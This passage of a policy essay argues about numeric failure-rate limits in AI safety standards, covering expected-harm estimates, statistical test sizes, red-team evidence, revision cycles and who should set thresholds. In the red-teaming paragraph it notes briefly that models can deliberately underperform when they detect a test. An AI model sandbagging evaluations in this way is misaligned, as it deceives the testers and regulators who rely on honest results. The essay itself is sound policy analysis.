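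Anterola and colleagues show how many estimates a limit would have to depend on. They calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed in 1% of them and cause $100,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An AI model that raises the success rate to 1.5% adds $5 million. They then adjust this figure for how the company releases the model, since open weights can increase the harm.

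The formula is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. The paper uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It presents its other cyber inputs as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

The critics' objection therefore holds for some dangers, but not for every behaviour. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, calculated that 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Such tests provide very little information about much lower rates. Even 100,000 clean tests would only halve the odds that the failure rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 rather than half that.

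For rare dangers, skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a longer list of prompts. In an example from Kaur, a team can draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harmful output, at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would not be evidence that a model is safe. A standard could therefore require testers to show that they can find known faults in models before their results count. This would not fully solve the problem, because models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

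A standard can reasonably omit a failure rate for biological weapons because the methods for measuring it are immature, but that reason doesn't justify omitting a limit on data leaks, which testers can define and count. A committee that groups both under "dangerous behaviour" will probably end up requiring a procedure for each instead of setting a limit on data leaks.

### Do numbers date too quickly?

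AI models change within months, so a five-year revision cycle is too slow. An outdated limit in a harmonised standard can do harm, because a provider that passes an easy old test still gets the presumption of conformity.

Some parts of a clause go out of date faster than others. The attacks in the test collection may be useless within a year, but the definition of a disclosure and the 3/*n* rule will be as valid in ten years as they are now. A committee can put the attacks in a separate document and require providers to replace a share of them every year.

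Anterola and colleagues use a trend instead of a fixed score to set the limit for models that automate AI research. Their method measures AI progress, works out the usual trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. The limit changes with the trend, so it stays current but also allows whatever pace has become normal. NIST's "marginal risk" has the same weakness.

Texts that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. The evaluation group METR, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of twelve published company safety policies, but the companies can change these policies whenever they like. Anthropic's earlier policy named cyber attacks as a possible serious risk and left the threshold to be decided later. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category without setting a threshold. A slow standards ballot would have made that change harder,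 but it would also have delayed any improvement. A minimum limit in a standard, with companies free to set stricter ones, seems the better compromise.

### Who should choose the number?

Choosing 0.1% means deciding how many applicants' files a company may expose, and a committee of engineers has no mandate to make that decision. ANEC argues that standardisation "must remain a technical tool that follows political decisions". This objection applies even more strongly to an international committee. Fort considers safety thresholds best suited to groups of like-minded countries, because they reflect a tolerance for risk that SC 42's broad membership is unlikely to share.

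Laws in California and New York define how large a catastrophe has to be, but they don't set an acceptable probability for one. The yearly chance of an event that kills 50 people could be limited to one in a thousand or one in a million, and someone has to choose the limit before a tester can work out a sample size.

The Commission could make that choice in its request for a standard, which would fit ANEC's call for clearer requests. JTC 21 would then decide only how to test for the limit, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that left the limit out. A request has less democratic authority than a law, but it is a public decision by an institution that answers to Parliament.

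If neither the legislators nor the Commission sets a number and the standard also omits it, the provider chooses, as in prEN 18228. In that case, a cautious minimum set by a committee, which the public can comment on and the Commission can correct, is easier to defend than no minimum.
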